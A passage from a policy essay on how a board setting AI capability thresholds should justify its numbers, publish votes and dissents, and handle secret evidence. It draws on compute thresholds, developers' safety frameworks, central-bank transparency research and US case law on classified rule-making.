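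The example is simplified because it assumes that restriction removes the whole danger. If restriction prevents only half the harm, the 1% cut-off rises to about 2%. Some laws also forbid this kind of reasoning. After *Whitman*, the EPA couldn't set an ozone limit by weighing what a needless restriction would cost. Officials who want a particular result can also publish a sound ratio and then adjust their estimate of *p* to get that result, so somebody still has to check the estimate.

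The regulator doesn't need an exact figure for *p*, only a judgment about which side of the cut-off it falls on. Experts who can't choose between 10% and 40% can still agree that both are above a 1% cut-off. Vermeule would object that under deep uncertainty there is no *p* to estimate, but his argument applies to fewer cases than he claims. It applies when the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the cut-off, such as from 0.5% to 5%, because the formula then doesn't settle the matter.

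### Counting computation

The best-known numerical lines in AI law are based on the computation used to train a model, not on what the model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced models, also uses 10²⁶.

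There are decent reasons to count operations. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, the number isn't dangerous to publish, and more computation has tended to produce more capable models. The reasons for the exact numbers are weaker. The European Commission explained in 2023 that 10²⁵ operations would cover the most advanced models then, GPT-4 and probably Gemini. The American figure was higher than the computation used to train any model known at the time, so it would apply to the next generation. Neither explanation identifies a danger that begins at the threshold, and nobody supposes that one begins exactly there. The EU law partly makes up for this by letting a developer argue that its model is an exception, and by letting the Commission change the number.

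Information that companies had kept secret has since weakened the case for 10²⁶. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A law with only that threshold would not cover those models. Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently.

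David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and warns that smaller developers would bear the costs. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later undercuts his account of leading models but not his concern about small companies. A fixed line will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve, and will cover more start-ups as computing gets cheaper. Sacks is mostly concerned about *F* and Anthropic about *M*, and a single count of operations can't address both concerns. Adding a condition about the developer's size, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, would help with the start-ups.

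OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Loss is a more direct measure of ability than a count of operations. But in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to his figures, reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Developers could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text worse. They still think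 a limit on loss would be better than nothing.

Kaplan would instead combine tests of what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring with measures of how much AI contributes to building new AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories. This is probably a better guide to danger than counting operations, but it requires many more judgments, each of which needs its own explanation.

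### How developers word their own thresholds

AI companies have been writing capability thresholds for several years, mostly in words. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the three main American developers in July. OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives a model a "High" cyber rating if, for example, it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold at all. A model can therefore cross one company's line and not another's, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has crossed either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against risk-management practice in industries such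 as aviation. Every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and words like "severe" appeared with no way to measure them.

Anthropic has also stopped naming in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its April 2026 policy instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. This has some merit, because a fixed test can become too easy or turn out to measure the wrong thing, and Anthropic concedes that its wording for the higher threshold, read literally, would already cover many models. But if the company chooses its evidence after seeing the results, readers lose one way to tell whether it chose the evidence to fit its conclusion. Anthropic could name the tests beforehand and keep its flexibility by explaining any later change.

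OpenAI handled the same uncertainty differently with GPT-5 in 2025. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model reached its High threshold for biological risk, but treated it as High as a precaution. In terms of the formula, OpenAI used a cut-off well below certainty because it thought a missed danger was worse than needless safeguards. That is a good reason, but it would have been more informative if OpenAI had said how many times worse. Without that figure, nobody can predict how much doubt will trigger the same precaution next time.

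Anterola and colleagues try to avoid defending a number. They propose extra safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network even occasionally, arguing that a line between "never" and "sometimes" is harder to dispute than one at, say, 5%. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while no model from before 2026 had completed it.

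This idea is appealing because going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is a real change in what models can do, but testing for that change still requires choosing numbers. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, and less than a 1% chance of failing a hundred. To guard against flukes, the proposal applies the rule to a statistical lower bound on the success rate, but that bound rises above zero after a single success, so one lucky run would still trigger the safeguards. Models also do better with a larger computing budget, which the proposal fixes at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). A regulator who adopted this line would still have to justify the number of attempts and the budget, but could do so publicly without revealing the simulated network.

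## Minutes, voting records and published dissent

The experts who set AI capability thresholds will often disagree, even after seeing the same test results. Their board can publish only its decision, or it can also publish each member's vote and reasons, and even a full transcript of the discussion. Central banks have tried most of these options. Some changed their disclosure rules on a known date, which has let economists study how the meetings changed.

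### What five central banks publish

At the US Federal Reserve, 12 officials vote on interest rates and another seven join the discussion. The Fed names any dissenters on the day of the decision and gives the rate they preferred. On 28 October 2026 the committee voted 10–2 to keep its rate at 3.75–4%. Both dissenters, Fed governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed head Beth Hammack, wanted a quarter-point increase, according to Sahm's *Interrogating confusion at the Fed* (2026).

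The Federal Reserve publishes minutes three weeks after each decision, according to its *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)*. The minutes summarise the arguments but generally don't attribute them to anyone. A full transcript comes out about five years after the meeting. Staff make it from an audio recording, edit it lightly and let the participants review it.

The Bank of England publishes its minutes with the decision. Since November 2025 they have included a paragraph on each member's views. Andrew Bailey, the governor, presented the change as a response to an outside review (*Monetary Policy Press Conference*, Bailey, 2025). The first minutes in this form covered a 5–4 vote to keep the rate at 4%. Reuters could report the same day that Bailey wanted to be sure inflation was still slowing before he voted for a cut. The Bank also releases transcripts of the second day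 of each two-day meeting, but only after eight years.

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, identifies its dissenters in the press release. About five working days later it publishes minutes that attribute each argument to a named member of its five-person board. In *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee*, Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) know of only two other central banks that name members in their minutes, the Czech National Bank and, since November 2025, the Bank of England.

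The Reserve Bank of Australia publishes its board's vote count without naming who voted which way. It began in July 2025 with a 6–3 vote to leave its interest rate unchanged, according to MNI's *RBA Review July 2025* (2025). The minutes follow two weeks later, and the August 2026 minutes still attribute views only to "members". An independent review had recommended this approach and, in a passage that The Adviser quotes, opposed naming members because that could "stifle open and frank discussions" and expose them to lobbying.

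The European Central Bank (ECB) discloses the least. It published no record of its meetings until 2015. It now issues an account, usually about four weeks after each meeting, that summarises the discussion without giving votes or names. Full transcripts stay closed for 20 years, according to the Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* In 2020, Germany's constitutional court demanded a fuller justification for one of the ECB's bond-buying programmes.

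### Discipline and conformity

Members of these committees care what outsiders think of their expertise, because it affects their next job or just their pride. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, explain two effects that openness could therefore have. (The FOMC, or Federal Open Market Committee, is the Fed's rate-setting committee.)

The discipline effect is that members prepare better when outsiders can see their work. It should be strongest for newcomers, whose reputations are still unsettled. In a simplified version of economist Bengt Holmström's standard model, a member's incentive to prepare is proportional to *v* / (*k* + *v*), where *v* is how clearly outsiders can see her work and *k* is how much they already know about her ability. If greater openness raises *v* from 1 to 3, the incentive rises from 0.50 to 0.75 for a newcomer with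 *k* = 1, but only from 0.10 to 0.25 for a veteran with *k* = 9.

The conformity effect makes members less likely to disagree openly. A member who is unsure of her own judgment would rather be wrong with everyone else than wrong alone. But some models predict that members who know their own ability will disagree more, because an unusual position can make them look clever. Either way, members would be speaking for the sake of their reputations.

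Fed chairman Alan Greenspan worried about conformity. He told Congress in 1993 that members couldn't test "half-thought-through" ideas if the public would soon read them, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

### The Fed's tapes

The Fed had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members knew that staff erased the tapes afterwards, but not that staff first typed up and filed transcripts. Greenspan revealed this in October 1993, under pressure from Congress, especially from Representative Henry González. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and, soon afterwards, all future ones after five years. Researchers could therefore compare meetings where members thought nobody would read their words with meetings where they knew people would.

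Meade (2002), in *Central Bank Decisions*, found that members voted against the chairman's proposal 8.9% of the time between August 1987 and the end of 1993, and 3.6% of the time from 1994 to 2002. The conformity effect predicts this drop in open dissent, but there are other explanations. For example, Greenspan had been chairman for more than six years by 1994, and earlier research had found that dissent tends to decline the longer a chairman serves.

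Votes are also a poor guide to what members thought, so Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared what members said in the three years before the change with what they said in the three years after. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew about the transcripts.

Gardner and Woolley doubt that this settles the matter. Members rarely disagreed with Greenspan even before the change, the decline was small, and some of the new members were moderates who may have agreed with him anyway. Gardner and Woolley looked at every meeting from 1978 to 2007 and counted the sentences containing words and phrases that people use when they reason, such as when giving evidence for a claim or assessing a cause. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but most of the increase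 began in 1987, when Greenspan became chairman. After controlling for the chairman, the state of the economy and other factors, they found that releasing transcripts had no significant effect on how much members reasoned. Members spoke more formally at first, but this mostly wore off.

Counting reasoning words is a crude test, because someone reading a prepared statement may use many of them without responding to anyone. Still, the result is some evidence against Greenspan's prediction that the meetings would become nearly useless.

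Hansen and colleagues better separated the effect of openness from changes in the economy by comparing newcomers with veterans in the same meetings. Both groups faced the same economy and the same chairman, but newcomers had more reason to care about their reputations, so if openness mattered, it should have changed their behaviour more. The researchers used a computer program to sort what each member said by topic, and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately.

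In the first part, members discuss the state of the economy, which they can prepare for. Here newcomers began to use more numbers and cover a wider range of topics than veterans did, which suggests discipline. In the second part, members debate what to do about interest rates and have to respond more on the spot. Here newcomers interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less language of disagreement, which suggests conformity.

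To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members talked about later. Newcomers had more influence after the change, particularly on Greenspan. The researchers concluded that newcomers were bringing more useful information and that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

This is the strongest of the three studies, but its last step is its weakest, because a committee can take up a newcomer's topic without making a better decision. None of the studies measured whether interest rates were closer to where they should have been. Their findings also differ on how the meetings changed. Hansen and colleagues found that meetings became less interactive, while Gardner and Woolley found that discussion passed from one speaker to another as often as before.

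### Naming members in Sweden

The Riksbank's experiment was a harsher test. Until May 2007 its minutes used phrases like "one member considered", and from June they named the member. The Riksbank published them after about ten days instead of five years, so a member's foolish remark would become public within a month.

Apel and colleagues compared anonymous minutes from 59 meetings with minutes that named the speakers from 66 meetings, up to April 2018. After adjusting for the board's experience, the financial crisis and other factors, they found that the minutes that named speakers were about 2,400 words longer. The average over the whole period was about 6,600 words. Members also referred more often to data and research when they were named. They made about 13 fewer separate contributions per meeting, so their speeches were longer and they had less back-and-forth.

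Members also became more consistent. They referred more often to what they had said at earlier meetings, and discussions at consecutive meetings became more similar. Martin Flodén, who served on the board for eleven years, said that named minutes made it harder to change position "quickly and without a good justification". He thought this did more good than harm. An official evaluation in 2011 had been more critical, saying that the meetings had become "something of a spectator sport" and might exaggerate splits within the board.

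The voting record doesn't support the complaint about splits. After the same adjustments, dissenting votes fell by about half a vote per meeting from an already low level. Apel and colleagues take this as a sign that members were thinking their positions through rather than clinging to them, and they report little evidence of conformity. But conformity would also reduce dissent, so the drop fits either explanation. The estimate also became too uncertain to count as a finding in a check that allowed for one unusually outspoken member.

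The study has two other weaknesses. The first is that the Riksbank had begun to publish a forecast of its own interest rate in February 2007, which gave the board a new subject to debate. Apel and colleagues removed every sentence about the forecast or interest rates, along with the sentences on either side, and got similar results, which addresses the problem reasonably well. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that they had only the minutes, not recordings, and the earlier minutes read more like a summary of a conversation. Some of the apparent decline in discussion may therefore reflect a change in how staff wrote the minutes.

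Even if the decline is real, it may not matter much in Sweden. The board meets its staff about two weeks before the decision, and a senior employee acts as devil's advocate. In a confidential survey, members said they almost always knew how they would vote before the final meeting. Naming speakers would do more damage on a committee that had no earlier chance to argue. Naming speakers might also move the real argument to private meetings beforehand, so that the public record would consist of speeches by members who had already decided.

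### Strong chairs and independent members

The Fed and the Riksbank had different customs about disagreement, which probably explains part of the difference in the results. Economists call the Fed's committee collegial, meaning that members argue in private and then take joint responsibility for a decision. The Riksbank's board is individualistic, so each member votes for the rate she prefers, and nobody expects the members to agree.

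Greenspan's committee deferred to him to an unusual degree. He spoke first in the debate on interest rates and proposed a rate, and Meade found that the committee adopted his proposal at all 40 meetings she examined from 1992 to 1996. Voting members spoke against his proposed rate 10.5% of the time in those meetings but voted against it only 6.7% of the time. By custom, members voted against him only if they found the proposal unacceptable, not just second best. According to one story, a chairman who lost the vote would have had to resign.

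The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee first met in June 1997. When Meade described its meetings in 2002, a deputy governor spoke first, the governor spoke last, and everyone voted at the same time. By then, its members had dissented 16.6% of the time, compared with 7.8% at the Fed since 1970.

Tsang and Yang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, looked for this hidden dissent over a longer period. They trained a computer model on the Fed's transcripts to recognise how members talk when they are about to vote no, and used it to find members who talked that way but voted yes. Only 6.93% of votes between 1976 and 2018 were against the decision, but they found that disagreement was much more common. In May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed argued that the committee should raise rates to prevent inflation, then voted to leave them unchanged.

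Members of a committee like Greenspan's disagreed in private discussion, so publishing that discussion gave them a reason to stop disagreeing. Naming members in the minutes revealed less about them on a board like Sweden's, where they already disagreed publicly through their votes. The delay before publication also matters. A transcript released five years later can affect a member's reputation, but it won't move markets. Minutes released within days let members explain themselves to investors, which may be why the Swedish speeches grew so long.

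The Fed has also changed since these studies. A governor's dissent in September 2024 was the first since 2005, and in 2025 governors dissented more than in any year since the late 1990s. Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, reports that Cook and Hammack's joint dissent in October was the first by a governor and a president in 34 years. Results from Greenspan's time may be a poor guide to how today's committee would respond to a new rule on openness, and an even poorer guide to how a new board for AI would.

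### What a dissent tells outsiders

A consensus statement contains only what everyone was willing to sign. When the Australian board split 6–3 in July 2025, a bank economist wasn't surprised that the statement contained so little, because "this was the text a split Board could agree upon", as he or she put it in a comment that Action Forex republished. People could learn more from the vote count than from the wording, because the count showed that a third of the board already wanted a cut.

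Published votes can help people predict the next decision. In research described on VoxEU, Horvath, Smidkova and Zapal checked whether interest rates at six central banks later moved in the direction that the minority of voters had wanted. The minority gave the right signal 80% of the time in Sweden, 71% in the Czech Republic, 67% in Hungary, 64% in Poland, and 54% in both Britain and the United States. The 54% figure is hard to judge on its own because rates can also stay unchanged, so a random guess would not necessarily be right half the time. In a further test, they found that the votes at all six banks contained information that financial markets hadn't already taken into account.

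They also built a model to find out when votes are informative. Votes are most informative when members vote independently, because each vote then reflects a separate reading of the evidence. If members follow the chair, nine votes may contain little more information than one. They concluded that votes at all six banks were independent enough to be useful. This is slightly surprising for the Fed, because Meade had found that disagreements voiced there in the 1990s didn't help predict later interest rates. They did help predict whether the committee would announce that it was leaning towards a rise or a cut.

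Predicting the next decision doesn't require members' names. The main measure in these studies is the gap between the average rate members voted for and the rate the committee chose, which anyone can calculate from an anonymous list of votes. The list does have to include the rates the dissenters wanted, because a tally of six to three doesn't show whether the three wanted a higher or lower rate.

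When votes are published with names, readers can see who was right over time. If a member warns about inflation for two years and inflation then arrives, people can give her next warning more weight. A dissent with reasons also shows readers the best case against the decision, made by someone who has read all the evidence and heard the majority's reply. Outside critics have usually done neither. For example, a dissenting official at the car safety agency could have asked about airbags before anyone had to sue.

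But a published dissent is no substitute for an explanation by the majority. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May 2026, thinks that markets rely too much on its guidance. At his first meeting, the Fed cut its statement to 132 words, from 341 in April, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*. The Fed still names dissenters, so it formally discloses as much about its votes as before. Even so, Sahm complains that outsiders can't tell why the majority acts as it does. After the October decision, one Fed official said that the committee had signalled a "gradual approach" in September. Sahm found no mention of this in the September statement or in the minutes. (Warsh once took a different view. In a report for the Bank of England in 2014, he called transparency "an essential best practice for central banks".)

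The Fed will also go from eight decisions in 2026 to six in 2028. William English, a former Fed official, argues that a committee that meets often can explain less, because people will soon see its next step. "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter," he said in an interview quoted by Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). An AI board that revised its threshold once a year would have a much longer gap between decisions.

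### What it costs

The Swedish evidence suggests that publicity leads members to make speeches instead of talking to each other. Members may also stick to a view because they have defended it in public. In experiments by the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann, people who had to write down a first estimate took less notice of later information. It made no difference whether anyone else saw the estimate, so early commitment may be the cause rather than publicity.

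Naming dissenters also shows people whom to pressure. President Trump was already trying to fire Cook when she voted against the October decision, so her dissent wasn't the cause. But a member in that position must wonder how her vote will look, and a less determined one might keep quiet. Lobbyists could also use a voting record to choose whom to target when a board splits 5–4 and they need to change only one person's mind.

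A split vote may also make a decision look weaker. Opponents can quote the dissent, and companies may delay complying if they expect the minority to win next time. But if the decision was close, companies planning for the next few years are better off knowing that it may change. A board that hides its divisions to protect its authority is also asking others to trust the decision more than its own members do.

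### Votes on an AI threshold

A board that sets capability thresholds should at least publish the vote count and what the minority wanted, on the day of the decision. This gives people most of what they need to predict the next change, without naming any member. A developer who learns that four of nine members wanted a stricter threshold has good reason to prepare for one.

The case for publishing names is less clear. AI is a small field, and many of the people who understand these tests have worked for the companies that the threshold would restrict, or may want to later. Publishing each member's vote would let outsiders notice if a member always sided with her former employer, but it would also let a future employer see how she had voted. Leaving names out wouldn't fully protect her, because people could still guess. After the Australian vote, the same bank economist thought it unlikely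 that the three votes for a cut had come from the governor, the deputy governor and the head of the Treasury. Such guesses would often be right on a board of five whose members give interviews.

Whether to publish votes by name probably depends on how easily members can be removed. The Supreme Court has kept the Fed's governors protected from dismissal at will, but after *Slaughter* the members of a new American AI agency would probably have no such protection. If a president could fire members for dissenting, named votes might mostly produce unanimity. The agency could instead publish each member's reasons anonymously and add the name when that member leaves. That would delay the check on conflicts of interest, so members would have to disclose their financial interests from the start.

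Delayed publication works better for transcripts than for reasons. A transcript released after five years would come too late to help correct a threshold, because developers would have replaced the models it concerned several times. But Hansen and colleagues found signs that publication disciplined Fed members even with a five-year delay, presumably because members knew from the start that people would read the transcripts. A board could therefore publish its reasons at once, when critics can still use them, and release the transcript later.

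The order of the meeting may matter as much as what the board publishes. At the Bank of England, members debate freely on the first day and read out prepared explanations of their votes on the second. The Bank transcribes only the second day for publication. Hansen and colleagues see this as an attempt to get the discipline without the conformity. An AI board could copy this format, and could also ask its chair to speak last and collect everyone's vote at the same time. If members follow the chair, outsiders will mainly learn the chair's view from even a very detailed voting record.

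### When the grounds for a dissent are secret

A board can publish that a member dissented without publishing why. From June 1997 to October 1998, according to Meade, the Bank of England's minutes showed only whether each dissenter wanted a higher or a lower rate. The same format would suit a board that, unlike the Bank, had dangerous evidence to withhold. It could announce, for example, that two of its nine members would have set the threshold lower. US biosecurity advisers disclosed about as much in 2012, when they reported a 12–6 split over a bird-flu paper.

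The board could often disclose more, because many disagreements don't depend on secret details. If the members agree on how likely a model is to be dangerous and differ only over how much worse a missed danger is than a needless restriction, the dissenter can publish her whole argument. She could also say, without describing the tasks, that the evaluators gave the model too few attempts or too small a computing budget.

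A dissent is hard to publish when it depends on one particular result. For example, a model may have found a way into a type of control system that hospitals still use, and the majority may think the result was a fluke. The dissenter can't publish the result. She could say publicly that she disagrees about the strength of the evidence, not about how much risk to accept, and put her full argument in the secret record. Readers couldn't judge whether she was right, but a legislator with access to the record would know to look for her argument and which part to read first.

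Publishing even the vote count can be hazardous. If a board announces that it decided by 5–4 not to restrict a named model, attackers learn that four experts who had seen the tests thought the model was dangerous. A vote on where to set a general threshold doesn't single out any product, so the board could publish those votes immediately and hold back votes on individual models until the developer has added safeguards or withdrawn the model.

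The majority can also use secrecy to silence a dissenter by ruling that her reasons are too dangerous to publish, much as the FCC blacked out its own engineers' criticism. It would be safer to let her write the public version of her dissent and have someone outside the majority check it only for dangerous details. If that person removes something, the board should mark the gap so that readers know to ask about it.

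## Rules that rest on classified evidence

A board that has to keep a dissenter's grounds secret will usually have to keep much of the majority's evidence secret too. American law entirely exempts a few rules from public rule-making. For the rest, it lets an agency withhold secret evidence from the public, sometimes only if a judge or the affected party learns something about it.

### Ways around public rule-making

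The notice-and-comment section of the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover a rule to the extent that it involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency can issue an exempt rule without publishing a proposal, taking comments or publishing a statement of reasons. The exemption depends on what the rule does, not on whether its evidence is secret, and courts apply it narrowly. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to apply the exemption to an Energy Department rule about civilian guards at a nuclear weapons test site. On foreign affairs, courts often ask whether public rule-making would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". A general rule about which AI models private companies may release would probably not qualify on either ground, even if the evidence for it were classified.

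An agency can also skip the proposal and the comments for "good cause" if they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but it has to explain why in the rule. In 2003 the US aviation authorities used this exception for rules that took licences away from pilots whom the government considered security risks. The D.C. Circuit accepted this because of the danger of another attack like those of September 2001. The exception suits emergencies better than permanent secrets. Once an emergency passes, the agency can take comments on a rule already in force, much as Judge Leventhal suggested in the cement case.

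Neither exception makes a rule immune from arbitrary-and-capricious review. A company with the right to sue can still demand a reasoned explanation, though the agency may give part of it to the judge in private.

### The attack a nuclear plant must withstand

The closest precedent for a capability threshold that rests on secret evidence is the "design basis threat" used by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC explains it as a general description of the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to resist. Each plant plans its fences, guards and training around this description, and stopping a stronger force is mainly the government's job. The NRC revised the design basis threat through public rule-making in 2007.

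The NRC wrote the first version of its design basis threat in 1977 and added vehicle bombs in 1994, the year after terrorists used one against the World Trade Center. After September 2001 it tightened the requirements through orders it kept from the public. Congress then told it to write a new rule and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks and threats from the air. The NRC invited comments on its proposal, *Design Basis Threat* (2005), and received 919, although it had explained that the documents containing the details were not public.

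The NRC's final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), describes the kinds of attack that a plant must resist. Several groups may attack at once from different directions. The attackers may be willing to die, have help from an employee, use incapacitating agents, bring a bomb by road or water, and attack the plant's computers. The rule doesn't give the number of attackers, the size of the bomb or the exact weapons. Those details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. Some of the details are classified, and the rest are "safeguards information", which is unclassified security information that the law lets the NRC withhold.

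The NRC did publish some of its reasoning about the secret number. Several commenters wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number who took part in the September 2001 attacks. The NRC replied that one official report had counted those attacks as four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted them as a single act by four teams. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) includes a draft explaining that the agency couldn't reveal the number but could describe how it was chosen, partly through a statistical analysis of terrorist group sizes. Critics could therefore object that past groups are a poor guide to future ones, although they couldn't tell whether the number was five or fifteen. The record also gives each commissioner's vote. Four approved the rule, and the fifth, Gregory Jaczko, disapproved in part.

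This is a fairly good record for an agency with real secrets to keep. But the NRC can change the secret documents without another public rule-making, as long as the changes fit the public text, and in 2007 it loosened that text by removing the upper limit on the attackers' weapons. The old rule described the weapons as "up to and including" a certain kind, while the new one uses only "including". In March 2022 the NRC (2022) announced that it had revised its guide to the design basis threat, including the attackers' characteristics, for the first time since 2007. The guide is secret, so the public can't tell whether the assumed attackers became stronger or weaker.

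The NRC treats these documents as guidance, which understates their force. The number of attackers presumably affects how many guards a plant has to hire, and nobody could work out that number from the words "multiple groups". Judge Posner held in the lion-fence case that an agency had to take comments on a number like that. The NRC's only good reason for not doing so is that publishing the number could help someone plan a raid.

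The law forbids the NRC to consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, and the draft in the voting record says that it didn't. But the draft also says that cost may influence the details of compliance in the secret documents, and outsiders can't check where the decision about adequate protection ends and the decision about details begins.

Plant operators know what they have to defend against. Congress also requires their defenses to be tested with mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The people who aren't told are mostly those who live nearby, whom the rule is supposed to protect.

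### The lawsuit over air attacks

Two campaign groups and the state of New York sued because the rule left out attacks by aircraft. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule 2–1 in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The NRC had included only threats that private guards could reasonably be expected to fight off, and private guards can't have anti-aircraft weapons. The majority thought it reasonable to leave hijacked airliners to the military and other federal agencies, while requiring plants to take steps to limit the damage from a crash.

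The challengers also complained that the NRC had relied on information they couldn't see. All three judges rejected the complaint, which the court's opinion covered in one paragraph. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC withhold safeguards information, and the NRC may draw on its own files and expertise when it makes a rule. The court said that earlier decisions against relying on undisclosed evidence concerned ordinary factual information. The duty to publish the studies behind a rule therefore seems not to apply when another statute authorises secrecy.

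Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on a different point. The NRC said its own engineering studies had found that a crash was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity. Its explanation mentioned none of the much more worrying studies in the public record. In 1982 Argonne National Laboratory had warned of "serious damage if not total meltdown", and in 2001 the NRC itself had found a substantial chance that a crash would be catastrophic for pools of spent fuel. Thomas added that the judges had to take the NRC's engineering studies "on faith", because it hadn't offered them to the court even in private.

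Thomas seems to be right. The NRC didn't have to reveal any secrets to explain why a public study from 1982 was out of date or didn't apply. The agency could have had good reason to keep its own studies secret, but it still had to respond to other people's. The majority could also have asked to read the secret studies before accepting the agency's account of them.

### What a named party receives

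When the government acts against a particular person or company, judges often read secret evidence in private, without showing it to the other side. Lawyers call this *in camera*, *ex parte* review. In three cases, the D.C. Circuit considered what the other side should get instead.

The first case concerned an Iranian opposition group that the United States had listed as a terrorist organisation in 1997. In 2008 the group asked the Secretary of State to remove it from the list, saying it had renounced violence in 2001 and handed over its weapons in 2003. The Secretary refused in January 2009, and only then gave the group a heavily blacked-out 20-page summary of the evidence. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* that the group had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the decision. The Secretary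 also had to say which sources she believed and which part of the legal test their information supported.

The government argued that an earlier summary would have made no difference because the main part of its case was classified, but the court wouldn't assume that. During the lawsuit, the government declassified an allegation that the group had trained women to carry out suicide attacks in Karbala, Iraq. The group called the allegation implausible, but had never had a chance to tell the Secretary so. The judges added that a convincing answer to the public evidence might have changed her view of the classified evidence too. They sent the case back and left the group on the list, where it stayed until 2012.

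The D.C. Circuit didn't decide whether the government may rely critically on evidence the other side never sees. It said the unclassified evidence had been enough on its own in the earlier terrorist-listing cases. Judge Karen Henderson thought precedent already allowed such reliance. She had read the classified file, found it sufficient, and agreed to send the case back only because she wasn't sure the Secretary had relied on it alone.

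Henderson wrote the court's opinion in the second case, *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon. The projects were near a US military installation, according to *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014). CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected to the purchase, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met officials and answered their questions, but nobody had told it what evidence it needed to rebut.

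The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure on constitutional grounds. Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut that evidence before losing its property. It had no right to see classified evidence or to learn the President's thinking. In November 2014 the government gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents that officials had withheld on national security grounds, according to a law firm's update, *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The update reported no change in the order to sell.

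In the third case, the US Treasury froze the assets of two Panamanian businessmen and their duty-free company in 2016, saying that they laundered money for drug traffickers. When they asked for the evidence, the Treasury sent a file that was nearly all blacked out. They sued, and the next day the Treasury produced a two-paragraph summary. Two months later it produced a longer one, with allegations specific enough to check. For example, it alleged that couriers had flown suitcases of cash to the company's shops at Panama City's airport, and it named a bank, a client and two property developments.

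The D.C. Circuit's *Fares v. Smith* (2018) upheld a lower court's ruling for the government, but on narrow grounds. The businessmen had demanded that the Treasury either hand over its evidence, or details of its sources, or take them off the list. The judges rejected that choice. They said that an unclassified summary can sometimes replace the evidence, if it gives the "who," "what," "when" and "where" of the allegations. They also listed what the businessmen could have asked for instead:

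- more detail about the allegations
- proof from the head of the agency that the hidden material was really sensitive
- a private reading of the full file by the judge
- access for a security-cleared lawyer, who couldn't tell the clients what the file contained

The list may help later challengers more than the ruling, which doesn't settle how detailed a summary must be when someone properly contests it.

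### Why a general rule triggers weaker rights

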